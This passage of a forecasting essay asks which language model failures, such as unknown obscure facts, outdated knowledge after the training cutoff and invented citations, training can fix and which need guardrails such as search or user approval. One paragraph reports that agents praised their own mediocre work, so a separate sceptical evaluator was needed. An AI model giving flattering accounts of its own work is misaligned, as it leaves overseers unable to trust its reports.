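The distinction predicts that models will make fewer false statements about facts that appear on only one web page, such as a decision at a town meeting, but will still not know many of these facts. Suppose a model in late 2027 can recall 300 of 1,000 such facts. Without search, the best it can reliably do is answer those 300 correctly and abstain on the other 700, however well it judges its own knowledge. With search, it could answer many of the 700, as long as the pages are still online and it reads them correctly.

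Models will remain prone to guessing when asked about famous people. *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) tested leading models without search on how Yudkowsky and Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, think people should treat current language models. Gemini 4 Carbon answered confidently that the two see no moral obligation to worry about such models' welfare. GPT-6 Astra gave a broadly similar answer but was less sure about Soares. Claude Fable 5.2 replied that both treat the question as serious, "as far as I know". The training data surely contain a great deal about both men but probably little about this opinion, so a model that abstains only when a name is unfamiliar will not abstain here.

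There is about an 85% chance that no leading model will correctly answer more than half of a fresh set of questions about one-page facts without search. The testers would have to exclude facts that a model could guess. If a model got 60% right, the forecast would be wrong, and missing knowledge would seem much more fixable than it does now. A separate prediction, that false statements will fall, is less certain, perhaps 70% likely, because customers may prefer models that always answer. It would be wrong if the leading models of late 2027 gave as many false answers to these questions as those of 2026.

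### Events after the training data ends by the end of 2027

Outdated knowledge is the easiest limitation to forecast. Anthropic's guide for people new to AI describes a model's knowledge as "frozen at a knowledge cutoff". OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, 14 months after the September 2024 cutoff that *HALLMARK* lists for it. The gap then grows for as long as people use the model.

A lookup does not become outdated in the same way. In *HALLMARK*'s tests, the detection rates of the reference-checking tool bibtex-updater varied by only about two percentage points between older and newer papers.

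There is about a 95% chance that, at the end of 2027, leading models without search will still do no better than an informed guess on the outcomes of events after their training data ends. This prediction would be wrong if a widely used model could reliably report the previous week's news with search off. Developers would have to update the weights almost continuously to achieve that, and a limitation that now needs a guardrail would then have a fix in the model. Training can already teach a model to respond that an event may be too recent for its training data, so false statements about recent events could become less frequent even though the model still lacks the information.

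Products that search will do much better, but some will do better than others. Bot Mutiny reports that accuracy in the midterm tests depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and that Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. This is roughly the pattern to expect if much depends on each company's search and safeguards, although the models differed too.

Demand for recent facts can also rise suddenly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai in one week before the vote were about elections and voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5%. The company also reports that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. But readers given a wrong deadline must follow the link to find the right one, and they have little time to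 do so on Election Day.

### Guardrails that move into the model

The most serious problem for the argument is that developers can train a model to do what a guardrail previously made it do. In 2022, people got better answers to mathematical questions by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The instruction was a guardrail because the benefit depended on it. Salesforce contrasts the early chatbots, which answered instantly, with later reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1. These models learned in training to work through a problem without being told to. A prediction in 2022 that the errors would always return without the instruction would have been wrong within about three years.

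Whether training can remove a limitation depends on what the guardrail supplies. The prompt "Let's think step by step" supplies a procedure, which a model can learn. Search supplies facts. A model can learn when to search and what to type, but it cannot learn the result of an election that has not happened yet. Requiring a user's approval before a payment supplies permission, which training cannot replace. Martin therefore advises engineers to remove parts that compensate for old weaknesses, but to consider asking for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse.

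By this reasoning, Zyskind's remedy should be easy to move into the model, because Astra already identifies unstudied questions correctly and only has to write that down. If the gap is still as wide at the end of 2027, after developers have tried to close it, learning a procedure is harder than this reply assumes.

An Anthropic engineer found that agents praised their own mediocre work, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making the agent critical of itself. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model now handled reliably, but it was still useful for harder ones. So a guardrail may not disappear all at once, because people give the better model more difficult work and need the guardrail there instead.

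The same guardrail can also become more useful as the model improves. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Anthropic let models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The software was the same, so the gain came from the models, but a tester who removed the summaries would not see it.

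### Source fixes that regress

A fix in the weights may not carry over to the next model. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than its predecessors, and GPT-5.1 invented more legal citations than early versions of GPT-4o. A lookup in a library catalogue can easily keep working through several generations of models, so it seems odd to call the fix in the weights more durable.

The objection is correct that a fix in the model may not last. The first step of the argument applies only to products that share the same weights, so it guarantees nothing about the next model. A fix lasts only if developers keep testing for the error and don't reward behavior that brings it back, such as guessing. The forecast for invented citations therefore assumes that developers will keep caring about them, which seems safe while judges are still sanctioning lawyers who file them.

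Regressions also look different from broken guardrails. An error brought back by new weights should appear in every product that adopts them, at about the same time, while an error caused by a failed search service should appear only in products that depend on it. A company that uses several models can protect itself against regressions by keeping cheap guardrails after they seem unnecessary. Looking up a title costs very little, so it is worth continuing even if the model has not invented one for months. An evaluator that multiplies the cost of every task is harder to justify, and the company would do better to test it again with each new model.

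### Users meet products, not bare models

Someone who asks a chatbot for a voting deadline needs the right date, whether it comes from the model's training or from a search. For this user, the right measure is the error rate of the whole product. A closed-book test could mislead them by making a model that searches well look worse than one that has memorized more.

The distinction is useful when someone moves from one system to another. A hospital may try a chatbot on the web, find it accurate, and then build its own service on the API without the chatbot's search tool. A student may switch to a cheaper version of a product that checks fewer claims. The accuracy they saw earlier is a reliable guide to the new system only to the extent that it came from model weights they are still using.

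It also matters to people who will never run such a test. A court that wants to know whether lawyers can soon stop checking citations has to consider every tool lawyers use, including old models and products without a lookup. Even if the best model stopped inventing cases tomorrow, the court would still need lawyers to check citations until the other tools went out of use.
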